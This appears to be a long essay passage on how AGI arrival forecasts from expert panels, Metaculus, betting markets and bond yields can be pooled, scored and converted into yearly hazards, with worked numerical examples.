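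Forecasts can also change what they predict. Arun describes several AI companies that use a shared forecasting system to decide how cautiously to release their models. The system predicts that competition will make most companies hurry. Each company reads this, concludes that it can't risk being the only slow one, and hurries. The forecast gets a perfect score, although a different forecast might also have come true if the system had made it instead. A published timeline could have the opposite effect. Lifland and colleagues' November update called for an urgent pause or slowdown in frontier development because they expected a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027. If governments took that advice, the forecast would have helped prevent the event. This problem affects every scoring method, but it is worse for chains in which each link is public and influences the next.

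### Scoring against what a panel will say

LEAP's panelists also forecast their own future votes, including the one that will settle whether AGI exists. Each of these forecasts can be scored directly against the later vote, with no intermediate forecasts.

The dispute over LEAP's question about slow, moderate and rapid progress by 2030 shows what this can do to the numbers. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) first objected that the published 23% for rapid progress was a predicted share of votes and not a probability. The pseudonymous blogger titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the possible answers are. Suppose an expert believes that rapid progress is 23% likely. They think the panel will recognise it with 90% probability if it happens, and will wrongly report it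 with 20% probability if it doesn't. The chance that the panel picks "rapid" is then

0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20% = 36%

The share of panelists who vote for "rapid" is a third quantity. In titotal's example, an expert thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. A large majority of panelists would choose "rapid" if that happened, and about a fifth would choose it otherwise. The expert should answer about 35% if scored by squared error, as LEAP's experts were on this question, but about 20% if scored by absolute error.

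Most panelists probably didn't do this arithmetic. The question ran to more than three pages, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and one superforecaster later said he had answered a different question from the one on the page. So the published 23% may mix beliefs about AI with predictions of votes, and nobody can now separate the two.

The institute corrected its wording but defended the design. Its researchers argued that people may well disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that a question without an agreed answer can't be used to judge who forecasts well. They also trust the panel more than any one member. Even if a panelist would call progress rapid whatever happened, they would like to know what that person expects the other experts to conclude. The researchers argued that the error didn't greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each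 of the report's five main findings.

The argument about scoring is good, but titotal's reply to the second argument is also convincing. If an expert gives a 50% chance that the panel will choose "rapid", readers can't tell from that number alone whether the expert trusts the panel and is unsure about AI, or thinks the panel votes at random.

The distortion may be worse for yearly hazards, because they are small. Suppose AGI has a 2% chance of arriving in a given year, and a 90% chance of being recognised by a majority of the panel if it does. If there is also a 1% chance that the majority votes "yes" in a year when AGI hasn't arrived, the probability of a "yes" vote is 2.8%. About 35% of the forecast would then come from the chance of a mistaken vote.

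For the 2030 question, titotal suggests asking experts for their own probability of each scenario, each scenario's chance of being the panel's most common choice, and the share of the panel that will agree with them if they turn out to be right. The institute could score the last two answers and publish the first as the expert's belief. The same approach would work for LEAP's AGI question, where forecasters have so far predicted only the vote.

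## What happens to the yearly numbers when forecasters disagree?

Suppose an organiser wants to pool forecasts from A and B and has no reason to prefer either. For 2027, A gives 20% and B gives 2%, which average to 11%. The pooled hazard then falls to 6.8% after five years without AGI and 4.1% after ten, even though A and B repeat the same numbers every January until AGI arrives.

### Why the pooled hazard falls

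Giving A and B equal weight means treating each as having a 50% chance of being right. Five years without AGI favour B by a factor of 2.8, which lowers the weight on A from 50% to about 27%. The pooled hazard for the sixth year is

0.266 × 20% + 0.734 × 2% = 6.8%

| Eventless years so far | Weight on A | Weight on B | Pooled hazard for the next year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 11.0% |
| 1 | 45% | 55% | 10.1% |
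| 5 | 27% | 73% | 6.8% |
| 10 | 12% | 88% | 4.1% |
| 20 | 2% | 98% | 2.3% |

The pooled hazard falls faster when forecasters are further apart. If H is the pooled hazard and V is the weighted variance of the individual hazards, an eventless year lowers the pooled hazard by V/(1 − H), provided each person's own hazard is constant. A's and B's hazards are each nine percentage points from the pooled 11%, so V is 0.0081 and the first eventless year lowers the pooled hazard by 0.9 points. If everyone agreed, V would be zero and the pooled hazard would not change.

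A falling pooled hazard therefore doesn't show that anyone on the panel expects AGI to become less likely with time.

### The same effect in death rates and interest rates

Demographers met this problem long ago, because people differ in their risk of dying in ways that records don't show. They call this hidden difference frailty. Vaupel and Yashin (1985), in *Heterogeneity's Ruses*, give the example of released prisoners, who reoffend less often the longer they have been out. Each prisoner may be reforming gradually, or there may be two groups with constant rates, one high and one low, and the high-rate group leaves the count sooner because its members reoffend sooner. In one of their calculations, 80% of a population has a hazard of 6% a year and the rest has 1%. The observed hazard starts at 5% and falls to about 1.4% after 75 years.

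With A and B, possible histories take the place of people. Out of 100 histories, 50 follow A's hazard and 50 follow B's. After ten years, about 5 of A's histories and 41 of B's still have no AGI, so anyone who has gone ten years without AGI is probably in one of B's.

Disagreement can also create a peak in the pooled hazard that no forecaster predicted. Vaupel and Yashin show that if most of a population has a steadily rising hazard and a few people are immune, the observed hazard rises and then falls. They use this to question the idea that marriages are most likely to fail after a few years, since some couples may never divorce. Likewise, if 19 panelists think the hazard of AGI rises every year and one thinks AGI will never come, the pooled hazard will eventually peak and decline.

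Comparisons between panels can mislead in a similar way. Suppose a second panel consists of B and someone who gives 10% a year. Its pooled hazard starts at 6%, compared with 11% for A and B. After ten years without AGI, it is 4.4%, compared with 4.1% for A and B. The panel with the more bullish member then looks more sceptical, because the ten years count more heavily against that member's forecast.

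Conditional forecasts have the same weakness. *Hazard ratios and their causal interpretation* describes an idealised medical trial in which a treatment halves everyone's hazard, but half of the patients start with a hazard five times that of the others. Suppose A and B agree that a deliberate slowdown would halve the hazard in every year, to 10% for A and 1% for B. That cuts the pooled 2027 hazard from 11% to 5.5%. After ten eventless years, the pooled hazard is 4.1% without a slowdown and 3.5% with one. Both forecasters still think the slowdown halves the hazard, but the pooled reduction is much smaller because ten eventless years are weaker evidence against A's forecast if there was a slowdown.

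Economists found the same arithmetic in discount rates, which determine how much a future payment is worth today. Nobody knows the right rate for payments a century away. Weitzman (1998), in *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate*, argues that people should average the present values rather than the rates. With continuous compounding, $100 due in a century is worth about $37 today at 1% and 67 cents at 5%. If the two rates are equally likely, the average is about $19, which corresponds to a single rate of 1.7%. Discounting at the average rate of 3% would give only $5. As the wait grows, the effective rate approaches the lowest possible rate, just as the pooled hazard approaches B's 2%.

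Weitzman's argument concerns one planner who is unsure which discount rate is right. *Gamma Discounting* (Weitzman 2001) extends it to disagreement among experts, using a survey of 2,160 economists. It finds that even if each economist believes in a constant rate, the spread of their opinions makes the effective rate decline significantly over time. This requires treating the share of experts who hold a view as the probability that it is right, which is questionable for AI timelines when many panelists have taken their view from the same few arguments.

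### Average first or split first?

The organiser can average either the forecasters' cumulative probabilities or their yearly hazards, and the results differ. Over five years, A's and B's cumulative probabilities are 67% and 10%, which average 38%. Their yearly hazards average 11%, and chaining five years at 11% gives 1 − 0.89⁵, or 44%. The gap is wider over the longer horizon of AGI by the end of 2050, where averaging the cumulative probabilities gives 69% and chaining the averaged hazards gives 94%.

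A two-year example shows where the gap comes from. A gives two eventless years a probability of 0.8², or 64%, and B gives them 96.04%, for an average of 80.02%. Chaining the average hazard of 11% gives 0.89², or 79.21%. The difference of 0.81 percentage points is the variance V from above. It arises because the same person gives the higher hazard in both years, which chaining the averages doesn't take into account.

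Statisticians call a pooling method externally Bayesian if updating each forecast and then combining them gives the same result as combining them and then updating. Plain averaging fails this test, but *(Non-)Commutative Aggregation* (2024) identifies an exception when the experts gave the same probability to what happened. A and B gave probabilities of 80% and 98% to an eventless 2027, so the order matters for them. *Combining Evidence* (2022) explains that the updated pool is still a weighted average of the updated forecasts, but with different weights. The table of A's and B's weights shows those changes.

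Logarithmic pooling avoids the problem. It takes the geometric mean of the probabilities that forecasters give to each arrival year, then rescales the results to add up to 100%. *Composite Bayesian inference* (2015) notes that this method preserves the ratios between the remaining possibilities when some are ruled out. Each year that passes without transformative AI rules out one arrival year. For A and B, the logarithmic pool has a constant hazard of 11.5%.

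But pooling A's and B's whole curves this way gives a 46% chance of AGI within five years, while pooling their answers to the single question "Will AGI arrive within five years?" gives 32%. Ordinary averaging gives 38% either way. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) reports that no formula can pass both tests, and that some statisticians think the tests are misguided because a pool isn't any one person's belief and needn't behave like one. That is a fair defence of a number that only summarises opinion, but it doesn't help an organiser who has to act on the number. Someone who believes that either A or B is right also can't accept a hazard that stays at 11.5% through fifty years without AGI.

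### What a yearly average asserts

The 38% is the correct chance of AGI within five years for someone who thinks that either A or B is right throughout. The 44% would be correct if a coin toss each January decided whether A's or B's hazard applied that year. Some causes of AGI, such as the state of the economy, might vary like this. But A and B mainly disagree about how hard AGI is to build, and the answer doesn't change from year to year.

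Suppose a panel asks A and B for their hazards each year and always publishes the plain average. It will publish 11% every year until AGI arrives. In effect, the panel treats a year without AGI as no evidence about which forecaster to believe.

Such a panel also breaks the rule that today's probability should equal the expected value of next year's. At the start of 2027, its probability of AGI by the end of 2031 is 38.4%. If 2027 passes without AGI, the plain average for the remaining four years is 33.4%. Combining this with the 11% chance that AGI arrives in 2027 gives an expected value of 40.7%, so the panel's probability will predictably rise by more than two points on average. If the panel reweights its members instead, its probability after a year without AGI is 30.8%, and the expected value equals the original 38.4%.

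Real panelists make some of this correction themselves, because they learn from what happens. Suppose A gives 80% probability to the 20% hazard and 20% to B's 2%, while B does the reverse. Their stated hazards for 2027 are 16.4% and 5.6%, which still average 11%. After five years without the event, A says 12.7% and B says 3.5%. The plain average is now 8.1%, most of the way from 11% to 6.8%. Weighting the two forecasters by the probability they gave to those five years brings the average to exactly 6.8%. Updated forecasts therefore reduce the error but don't remove it, and reweighting them doesn't count the evidence twice.

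An unweighted average is still a good description of current opinion. It is the right number for a newspaper to report if it wants to say what the average panelist believes about 2032 at the start of that year. Readers go wrong when they multiply a series of these averages together, or treat a flat series as evidence that the outlook hasn't changed.

If AGI is slow to arrive, failing to update the forecast worsens the log score. After five years without AGI, the reweighted pool has a total penalty of 0.48 nats, compared with 0.58 for the fixed 11% forecast. If AGI arrives in year three, however, the fixed forecast does slightly better, with 2.44 nats against 2.61, because the reweighted pool had begun to favour B.

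### Why medians make it worse

Many surveys publish medians so that a few extreme answers can't dominate. But taking the median separately for each year can leave out most of the probability that forecasters assign over several years. Suppose three people each give AGI a 30% chance of arriving within three years, but one puts all of that probability in the first year, one in the second, and one in the third. In each year, two of the three hazards are zero, so the median hazard is 0%. Combining the yearly medians gives a 0% chance of AGI within three years, although all three people said 30%.

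Averaging the hazards in this example gives 10% a year, or 27% over three years. The chained figure is too low here but was too high for A and B, so an organiser can't fix chained averages by always adjusting them in the same direction.

Even when the curves never cross, a median doesn't reflect some evidence that would change an average. If three forecasters give constant hazards of 20%, 10% and 2%, the median stays at 10% every year. The reweighted average falls from 10.7% to 5.7% after ten eventless years.

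Murphy and colleagues switch from medians to averages when LEAP's panelists have to divide 100% among several scenarios, because separate medians may not add up to 100%. A forecast of the arrival year also divides 100% among scenarios, one for each year and one for "never". The safest procedure is to collect each person's full curve and average the curves before splitting the result into yearly hazards.

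### How much experts disagree

LEAP provides the best measurement of disagreement among AI experts. For questions about quantities, Murphy and colleagues fit a distribution to each expert's answers and combine the distributions with equal weight. They then split the variance of this pool into two parts:

total variance = average of the experts' own variances + variance of the experts' mean forecasts

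Across all such questions, the experts' individual uncertainty accounts for 49% of the total variance and disagreement between them for 51%. If the experts agreed on one central estimate but stayed as uncertain as they are, about half of the variance would remain.

Experts disagree widely on some questions. When they forecast what share of sales of newly approved American drugs in 2040 would come from drugs discovered with AI, a quarter gave a median of 50% or more and another quarter gave 10% or less. Explaining their forecasts for general AI progress in writing, one expert saw "wide consensus on the rapid evolution of AI", while another called the rapid scenario "unhinged". An organiser can't avoid the disagreement by recruiting from a single profession, because computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists gave similar ranges of answers.

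The portion of the variance that comes from disagreement between experts can rise or fall as the horizon lengthens. In forecasts of the share of American work hours that will involve generative AI, it rose from 35% for 2025 to 47% for 2030. In forecasts about drug discovery, it fell from 59% for 2030 to 52% for 2040, as individual experts became less sure of their own answers.

The 51% can't be applied directly to AGI, because the share of variance that comes from disagreement depends on the question, even when the forecasters stay the same. Disagreement between A and B accounts for 29% of the variance in the arrival date, 35% in whether AGI arrives within five years, and only 8% in whether it arrives in 2027. The rest comes from A's and B's own uncertainty.

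Murphy and colleagues also warn that pooling well-calibrated forecasts can produce a miscalibrated one. Suppose two people start from a 10% chance of AGI by some date, and each finds independent evidence that raises it to 20%. Their average is 20%, but someone who had both pieces of evidence should say 36%. Averaging makes more sense for people who have seen the same evidence and interpret it differently, which is closer to most AI forecasters' situation.

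### Metaculus questions that don't fit together

Metaculus has separate questions on when a "weakly general" AI and a general AI will arrive. The weaker system mostly has to pass tests of language, mathematics and one video game, while the stronger one must also be able to assemble a model car. In July 2026, the median forecasts were September 2027 for the weaker system and November 2030 for the stronger one, about 38 months later. Each question had at least 1,800 forecasters.

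Another question is about the number of months between weak AGI and the first superintelligent AI. *Are Metaculus AI Timelines Inconsistent?* compares the answers at an earlier date, when the medians for weak and general AI were 57 months apart. Forecasters expected superintelligence only about 26 months after weak AGI, though most people would expect it to take longer than general AI. If both figures are median waits with a constant hazard, they imply that, after weak AGI, the hazard is 14% a year for general AI and 28% a year for superintelligence. *Do short timelines impact the tractability of 80k's advice* records a larger mismatch, with 11 years between weak and general AI but about ten months between the first AGI and superintelligence. One participant in that discussion said the inconsistency had been pointed out at least twice before and had persisted.

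Individual forecasters may be consistent despite the mismatch. Different people answer different questions, some forget to update old answers, and the questions may define weak AGI differently. A commenter on the earlier comparison also noted that subtracting one median from another doesn't necessarily give the median gap. Suppose one person expects weak AI in 2026 and general AI in 2033, a second expects them in 2028 and 2030, and a third expects them in 2034 and 2035. The median dates are 2028 and 2033, five years apart, but the median gap between each person's two dates is two years.

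The July 2026 forecast for general AI also has a declining hazard. Metaculus put the middle half of the distribution between March 2028 and October 2036, which implies a hazard of about 16% a year until March 2028, 14% from then until the median date, and 11% after that. Disagreement alone could produce this decline, but it could also occur because individual forecasters expect the hazard to fall. We can't tell which from the published distribution.

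### How a betting market shifts weight

A betting market can reweight forecasters without an organiser, by moving money from those who were wrong to those who were right. This is clearest with Kelly betting, a rule for sizing bets so that a bettor's money grows as fast as possible in the long run. If a contract costs m and pays $1 when an event happens, a bettor following this rule who gives the event probability p stakes (p − m)/(1 − m) of their money on it when p is above m, and (m − p)/m against it when p is below m.

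*Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors* (Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock, 2012) proves that if everyone bets this way, the price equals the average of their beliefs, weighted by wealth. Suppose A and B have $50 each and bet on whether AGI will arrive in 2027. The price is 11 cents. A stakes $5.06 on AGI, and B stakes $40.91 against it. If the year passes without AGI, A has $44.94 and B has $55.06. If AGI arrives, A has $90.91 and B has $9.09.

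After a year without the event, A holds 45% of the money, equal to A's weight in the pooled forecast. The price for 2028 is therefore 10.1 cents. Each year's price continues to match the pooled hazard, falling to 6.8 cents after five years without the event. The price follows Bayes' rule even though A and B never change their minds. Beygelzimer and colleagues confirmed this in simulations of 100 traders with fixed beliefs, in which the price closely followed how often the event had occurred.

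They also prove that the market's total log score can't be worse than any trader's by more than ln(1/w), where w is the trader's starting share of the money. With A and B, this limit is 0.69 nats, and it holds even if both are wrong about AGI. The limit is looser in a larger market. With 100 equally wealthy traders it is 4.6 nats, which is more evidence than A could expect to gain over B in the whole wait for AGI.

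Many real bettors stake only a fraction of the Kelly amount, because they are cautious or give some weight to the market price. Money then changes hands more slowly. If A and B both bet half as much, the price after five years without the event is 8.8 cents instead of 6.8.

Interest rates can follow the same pattern. Jouini and Napp (2008), in *How to aggregate experts discount rates*, model a market of people with logarithmic utility, who value each doubling of their wealth equally and so bet by the Kelly rule. The market's discount rate is a weighted average of their individual rates and falls over time towards the lowest one, as in Weitzman's argument.

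### When prices don't equal average beliefs

These results depend on how people bet. Manski (2004), in *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets*, considers traders who have a fixed budget and care only about expected profit, so they stake everything on one side, however small their advantage. If budgets are unrelated to beliefs, the price equals the share of traders whose beliefs are above it. At a price of 75 cents, 75% of traders think the contract is worth more, and the average belief across all traders could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%.

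For a price π, Manski's limits on the average belief are π² and 2π − π², so a price of 11 cents for AGI in 2027 would be compatible with an average belief between 1% and 21%.

Suppose half of the traders hold beliefs very close to A's 20%, the other half hold beliefs very close to B's 2%, and all have equal budgets. In Manski's market, the price is about 20 cents, rather than the 11 cents that would match their average belief. If traders reinvest everything and AGI doesn't arrive, the price stays there for three years while those who bet on AGI lose their money. In the fourth year, it drops to about 2 cents. An observer would see a sudden loss of confidence in AGI, even though no trader had changed their beliefs.

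Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, reply that Manski's traders are an extreme case. If traders have logarithmic utility, the price equals their average belief, or the wealth-weighted average if richer traders hold different views. Under other common assumptions about how much traders dislike risk, the price was typically within one percentage point of the average when beliefs were spread over a range of ten points.

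This is reassuring for elections, where prices are often near 50 cents. But Wolfers and Zitzewitz found that the gap grows when beliefs are more spread out and when prices approach $0 or $1. Both conditions hold for yearly AGI hazards, since A and B alone are 18 points apart and most single-year forecasts are low. A one-point error matters little for a candidate with a 55% chance of winning, but it would change B's hazard by half.

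Money entering or leaving the market can also keep the price from updating, because the Kelly result assumes that neither happens. Suppose that every January A adds money from a salary and B withdraws winnings, so that each starts the year with $50. The price then stays at 11 cents, the plain yearly average, until AGI arrives. Newcomers attracted by excitement about AI would have a similar effect if they share A's view. Even in a market that updates perfectly, a risk premium could make the price differ from what traders believe.

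Manski suggests asking people for their probabilities directly and paying them according to a proper scoring rule. This also shows how much their beliefs differ, which a market price doesn't.

### When forecasters mean different events

So far A and B have been forecasting the same event, but forecasters who seem to disagree are often forecasting different events. Suppose one person gives a 20% chance that an AI system able to do any office job will exist by the end of 2027, and thinks that if it does, there is a 10% chance that such systems will be doing most office work by then. This person therefore gives a 2% chance that such systems will be doing most office work by the end of 2027. If A's forecast of 20% is for the system existing and B's forecast of 2% is for its wide use, A and B could agree completely.

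Averaging the two numbers would give 11%, which isn't anyone's probability for either event. Reweighting would be worse, because if neither event happened in 2027, the calculation would shift weight towards B even though that result would be no reason to trust B more. If the system arrived but few people used it, A's event would have happened and B's would not, so no single outcome could be used to score both forecasts.

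Current forecasts differ in this way. Lee (2026), in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (roughly, "Will the AGI 2027 forecast be scored?"), compares LEAP's AGI and the AI Futures Project's Automated Coder with a prediction from the investor Nathan Benaich. Benaich's *State of AI Report*, published in October 2026, ends its list of predictions for the next 12 months with "AGI 2027". He grades his predictions every year and says that a prediction with several conditions must meet all of them. He counted two of the previous year's ten as right, five as partly right and three as wrong. But he doesn't define AGI, so even a strict grader will have no conditions to check.

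Definitions also affect how much forecasts move. Sarma and colleagues note that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys of AI researchers, the median date for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the date for full automation of labour moved 48 years earlier. If a panel lets its members choose their own definitions, a change in who answers can therefore look like a change in the hazard.

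Forecasters can still disagree after they agree on a definition. Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timelines. To separate real disagreement from differences in definition, organisers can ask every forecaster about every definition. In the example above, both people would give 20% for the system's existence and 2% for its wide use, so there would be no differing forecasts to pool.

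## Can market prices be read as yearly forecasts?

Traders can already bet on when AGI will arrive. If one contract pays a dollar if AGI arrives before 2028 and another pays a dollar if it arrives before 2030, their prices give two points on a cumulative curve, which can be split into yearly hazards in the same way as a forecaster's curve. But a price also depends on how much traders will value a dollar if AGI arrives and how long they must wait to collect it. These hazards may therefore not be more trustworthy than a survey's, even though people who bet badly lose money.

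### From contract prices to hazards

Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?* lists three such contracts. In a 2026 snapshot, their price-implied probabilities were 15%, 26% and 44%:

| OpenAI achieves AGI before | Price-implied probability | Survival probability | Yearly hazard since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 85% | – |
| 2028 | 26% | 74% | 12.9% |
| 2030 | 44% | 56% | 13.0% |

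The hazard is nearly constant at 13% a year. That is close to the 14% to 16% implied by Metaculus' July forecast for general AI, and almost eight times the 1.7% implied by the LEAP medians.

The contracts pay if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI. The company can choose its own definition, and it may have commercial reasons to announce early or other reasons to stay silent. If another company attains AGI first, the contracts pay nothing. The 13% is therefore the hazard of an OpenAI announcement, which could be higher or lower than the hazard of AGI.

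Trading costs also make the implied probability less precise. Octagon AI lists prices for the same question on Kalshi, an American exchange for bets on future events. For arrival before 2030, "yes" cost 48 cents and "no" cost 57 cents, so a trader would pay $1.05 for a pair that returns $1. The "yes" price implies a probability of 48%, and the "no" price implies 43%. When split into years, the "yes" prices give a hazard of 15.0% for 2028 and 2029, while the "no" prices give 11.6%.

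### What a dollar is worth if AGI arrives

A larger distortion would remain even if trading were free and everyone agreed on what AGI means. Suppose a contract pays $1 at the end of the year if AGI has arrived, and traders think this has probability p. Let m be the value to them of a dollar if AGI arrives, divided by its value if it doesn't. If a dollar without AGI is worth 1, the "yes" contract is worth p × m and the "no" contract is worth 1 − p. Someone who owns both is certain to receive a dollar, so a guaranteed dollar is worth pm + 1 − p. The price of "yes", as a share of the price of a guaranteed dollar, is

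price-implied hazard = pm / (pm + 1 − p)

The odds implied by the price are m times the odds that traders believe in, so the price equals their probability only if m is 1.

In a common economic model, the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of a person's consumption. Someone whose consumption would double if AGI arrived then has an m of 0.25, and someone whose consumption would fall by 29%, perhaps because AI takes over their job, has an m of 2. This is what the price shows if traders believe in a hazard of 5%:

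| m | Price-implied hazard | Cumulative probability after 20 such years |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 1.3% | 23% |
| 1 | 5% | 64% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 86% |

In the first row, AGI kills everyone. Nobody would survive to collect on the "yes" contract, so the contract is worth nothing however likely the event is. If half of the futures in which AGI arrives end in extinction and money keeps its ordinary value in the other half, m is 0.5.

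The premium can also make very different forecasts produce the same price. If m is about 0.08, forecaster A's hazard of 20% produces a price of 2%, which equals B's hazard. In the same model, m is that low if AGI makes traders about three and a half times richer. An observer who saw only the 2% price couldn't tell whether traders shared B's scepticism or expected AGI soon and thought they would have little use for money afterwards.

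Scoring such a price as a forecast would make the market look more accurate than its traders until AGI arrived. With an m of 0.25, the price's log loss is 0.013 nats for each year without AGI, compared with 0.051 for the 5% that traders actually believe. In the year AGI arrives, the loss is 4.34 nats for the price and 3.00 for the traders' belief.

People with different values of m will trade even if they agree about AGI. Suppose a worker has an m of 2, a shareholder has an m of 0.25, and both think AGI has a 5% chance of arriving this year. The worker would pay up to 9.5 cents for the "yes" contract, as insurance against losing a job, and the shareholder would sell it for anything above 1.3 cents. Heavy trading therefore doesn't show that people disagree about timelines. Each trade gives the worker more money if AGI arrives and the shareholder less, which brings their values of m closer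 together. If everyone could insure themselves fully, everyone would end up with the same m. But few workers buy insurance against AGI, so the price depends on who is in the market. Wealth-weighting is a separate problem that affects the p in the formula, because richer traders' beliefs count for more.

The premium also depends on the contract. An announcement by OpenAI might change few people's incomes within the year, so m for the contracts above could be close to 1. A contract on whether AI multiplies economic growth would have a much lower m. The contracts with the smallest premium are therefore likely to be the least informative about transformative AI.

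The 20-year figures in the table come from chaining one-year bets. A single contract that pays out after 20 years needs its own m. If this m is also 0.25, the price of a 64% probability is 31%, which converts to a hazard of 1.8% a year instead of the 1.3% from one-year bets. But m is probably far lower for a distant payment. If growth rises from 2% to 30% a year, ten years later people consume about 11 times what they otherwise would, and m is below 0.01. The price of a contract that pays only at a distant deadline would then give almost no weight to early arrivals, which matter most to anyone making plans now. Paying out as soon as AGI arrives reduces this problem.

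### The cost of waiting

Prices of distant contracts are also biased by traders' reluctance to tie up money for years, the problem that chained markets are meant to solve. This bias exists even for events that have no effect on the value of money. Maresca (2026), in *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?*, sets out the economist Werner Antweiler's argument that this reluctance pulls prices towards 50%. When a contract trades at about 20 cents, a "yes" buyer ties up 20 cents and a "no" buyer ties up 80. Correcting a two-cent error in the price therefore earns the "yes" buyer a return of 11%, but the "no" buyer only about 2.5%. Traders have a stronger reason to correct a price that is too low than one that is too high, so low prices drift up. Above 50 cents the incentives are reversed, and prices drift down.

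B's forecast, which gives AGI an 18.3% chance of arriving within ten years, shows how large the effect could be. If everyone shares this belief, wants a return of 4% a year and can collect only at the end of the ten years, nobody will pay more than 12.4 cents for "yes" or 55.2 cents for "no". The "yes" price can then be anywhere between 12.4 and 44.8 cents without giving anyone a reason to trade. These prices correspond to hazards of 1.3% to 5.8% a year. The middle of the price range, 28.6 cents, corresponds to 3.3% a year, even though every trader believes the hazard is 2%.

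Real markets show a bias in this direction. Maresca describes a 2013 study by Page and Clemen of more than 500,000 transactions in 1,787 markets on Intrade, a former betting exchange. Prices were reasonably well calibrated near the end of a market, but further from the end, likely events were priced too low and unlikely ones too high, by about 5 to 11 percentage points. Page and Clemen explain this by a range of prices at which people prefer not to trade, which is wider on the side that ties up more money.

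Kalshi began paying interest on open positions in October 2024, and Polymarket followed in September 2025. The rates are similar to those on savings accounts, so the payments don't fully compensate a trader who would otherwise buy stocks. The interest is also based on a position's current value, so someone who pays $500 for contracts that then fall to $250 earns interest on $250.

Few long markets have finished since the change, so Maresca tested it with language models acting as traders. Each model received the same information whether the market would end in four days or two years, which removes the usual problem that people know less about distant events. The longer wait made prices less accurate by only 0.72 percentage points, whereas Antweiler's theory predicts about 6. Interest removed about 83% of that loss and raised the share of their wealth that traders put into two-year markets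 from 17% to 62%, compared with 75% in four-day markets.

The true bias could be larger, because language models may trade more rationally than people do and two years is short for an AGI contract. Interest compensates traders for waiting, but it doesn't correct for m, since someone who expects to be rich or dead after AGI will still pay too little for a dollar that arrives only with AGI. Chained markets that settle every year would shorten the wait, but they would have the same problem.

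### Splitting a bond yield into yearly rates

Government bonds have far more traders than any betting exchange, and some run for 30 years. A bond's yield is the yearly return from holding it until it matures. Economists who look for signs of AI in yields prefer real yields, which exclude inflation. The United States issues bonds called TIPS, whose payments rise with consumer prices, so their yields are real yields.

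A long yield is an average over many years, so it has to be split before anyone can compare it with a yearly hazard. Suppose a bond that makes a single payment in ten years yields 2% a year, and a similar one that pays in 11 years yields 2.1%. The rate for the eleventh year alone, called the forward rate, is

(1.021¹¹ / 1.02¹⁰) − 1 = 3.1%

The calculation works like the one for hazards, with bond prices in place of survival probabilities. A difference of 0.1 points between the two yields changes the rate for one year by 1.1 points.

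The jump could reflect a forecast about the eleventh year. If investors thought there was a 1.1% chance that everyone would die that year, the longer bond would be worth 1.1% less and the forward rate would rise by about 1.1 percentage points. They might also expect faster growth that year, for reasons explained below.

But the jump could also be a term premium, the extra return investors want for holding a long bond, whose price may swing widely before it pays out. If investors expect an ordinary interest rate of 2% in the eleventh year and want an extra 1.1 points for the risk, the forward rate is 3.1% and contains no forecast about AI. Nobody can observe the term premium directly, and it can be negative if investors value long bonds as protection against bad times. TIPS may also carry a liquidity premium, because they can be harder to sell than ordinary bonds.

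"Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r*?" (Christensen and Rudebusch, 2026) uses four statistical models to estimate the average real short-term rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. All four models remove the term premium, and two also remove the liquidity premium. All four estimates have risen by about one percentage point since 2020 or 2021, but at any given date they typically span about a point. An error that large is half of B's hazard, so the level of these rates can't distinguish a small yearly chance of catastrophe from none.

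### Should transformative AI raise interest rates?

In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real interest rates should rise if investors expect transformative AI soon, whether they expect it to go well or badly. In their good case, AI raises global growth above 30% a year. People who expect to be much richer have little reason to save and may want to borrow. In their bad case, AI causes human extinction, and people who expect to die have no reason to save either. When people save less, borrowers have to pay higher interest rates.

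In its simplest form, the relationship is

real interest rate ≈ ρ + γg + h

Here ρ measures impatience, g is the growth of consumption, and h is the yearly probability of extinction. γ measures how quickly the value of an extra dollar falls as people get richer. In the model used above for m, γ is 2, so that value falls with the square of consumption. If ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and nobody fears extinction, the rate is 3%. Growth of 30% would raise the rate to 31%, and a 2% yearly chance of extinction, with growth still at 2%, would raise it to 5%.

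Suppose, in the same framework, that growth is 2% a year until transformative AI arrives and 30% afterwards, and that γ is 1. B's hazard of 2% then adds about 1.7 percentage points to the 30-year real yield, and A's hazard of 20% adds more than 15. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), a podcast interview recorded in March, Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within its historical range. If this simple model is right, bond investors can't share A's forecast. They could share B's, but then everything else would account for only about one point of the yield.

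Halperin's conclusion is also limited. He thinks the interest rate is strong evidence against 30% growth in the near future, and that even 10% growth would raise it a lot. He doesn't think anyone could detect an expected rise in growth to 5%, though that would still be astounding by American standards. He also thinks growth could accelerate rapidly later. He spoke months before METR estimated that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed, so investors may have changed their minds since.

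Earlier writers drew stronger conclusions. *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023) cited a one-year real rate of 1.2% in May 2023 as "utterly at odds" with AGI in the next 20 years. A one-year rate covers only the coming year, so it couldn't have reflected AGI expected in 2035 even if investors had been sure of it. The essay's other figure, a 30-year rate of 1.6%, was more relevant. The original forum post by Chow, Halperin and Mazlish was more careful. It said low long-term rates could show either that transformative AI is unlikely within 30 to 50 years or that markets are badly wrong about it.

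Chow and colleagues' argument depends on growth raising real interest rates, which economists dispute. Using inflation-linked bonds from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, they found that higher real rates at horizons of 10 to 20 years tended to precede faster growth. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation and that the data points overlap. Surveys of professional forecasters in 89 countries gave similar results. Expected growth was nowhere near 30% in any of these countries, so applying the relationship to transformative AI means extrapolating far beyond the evidence.

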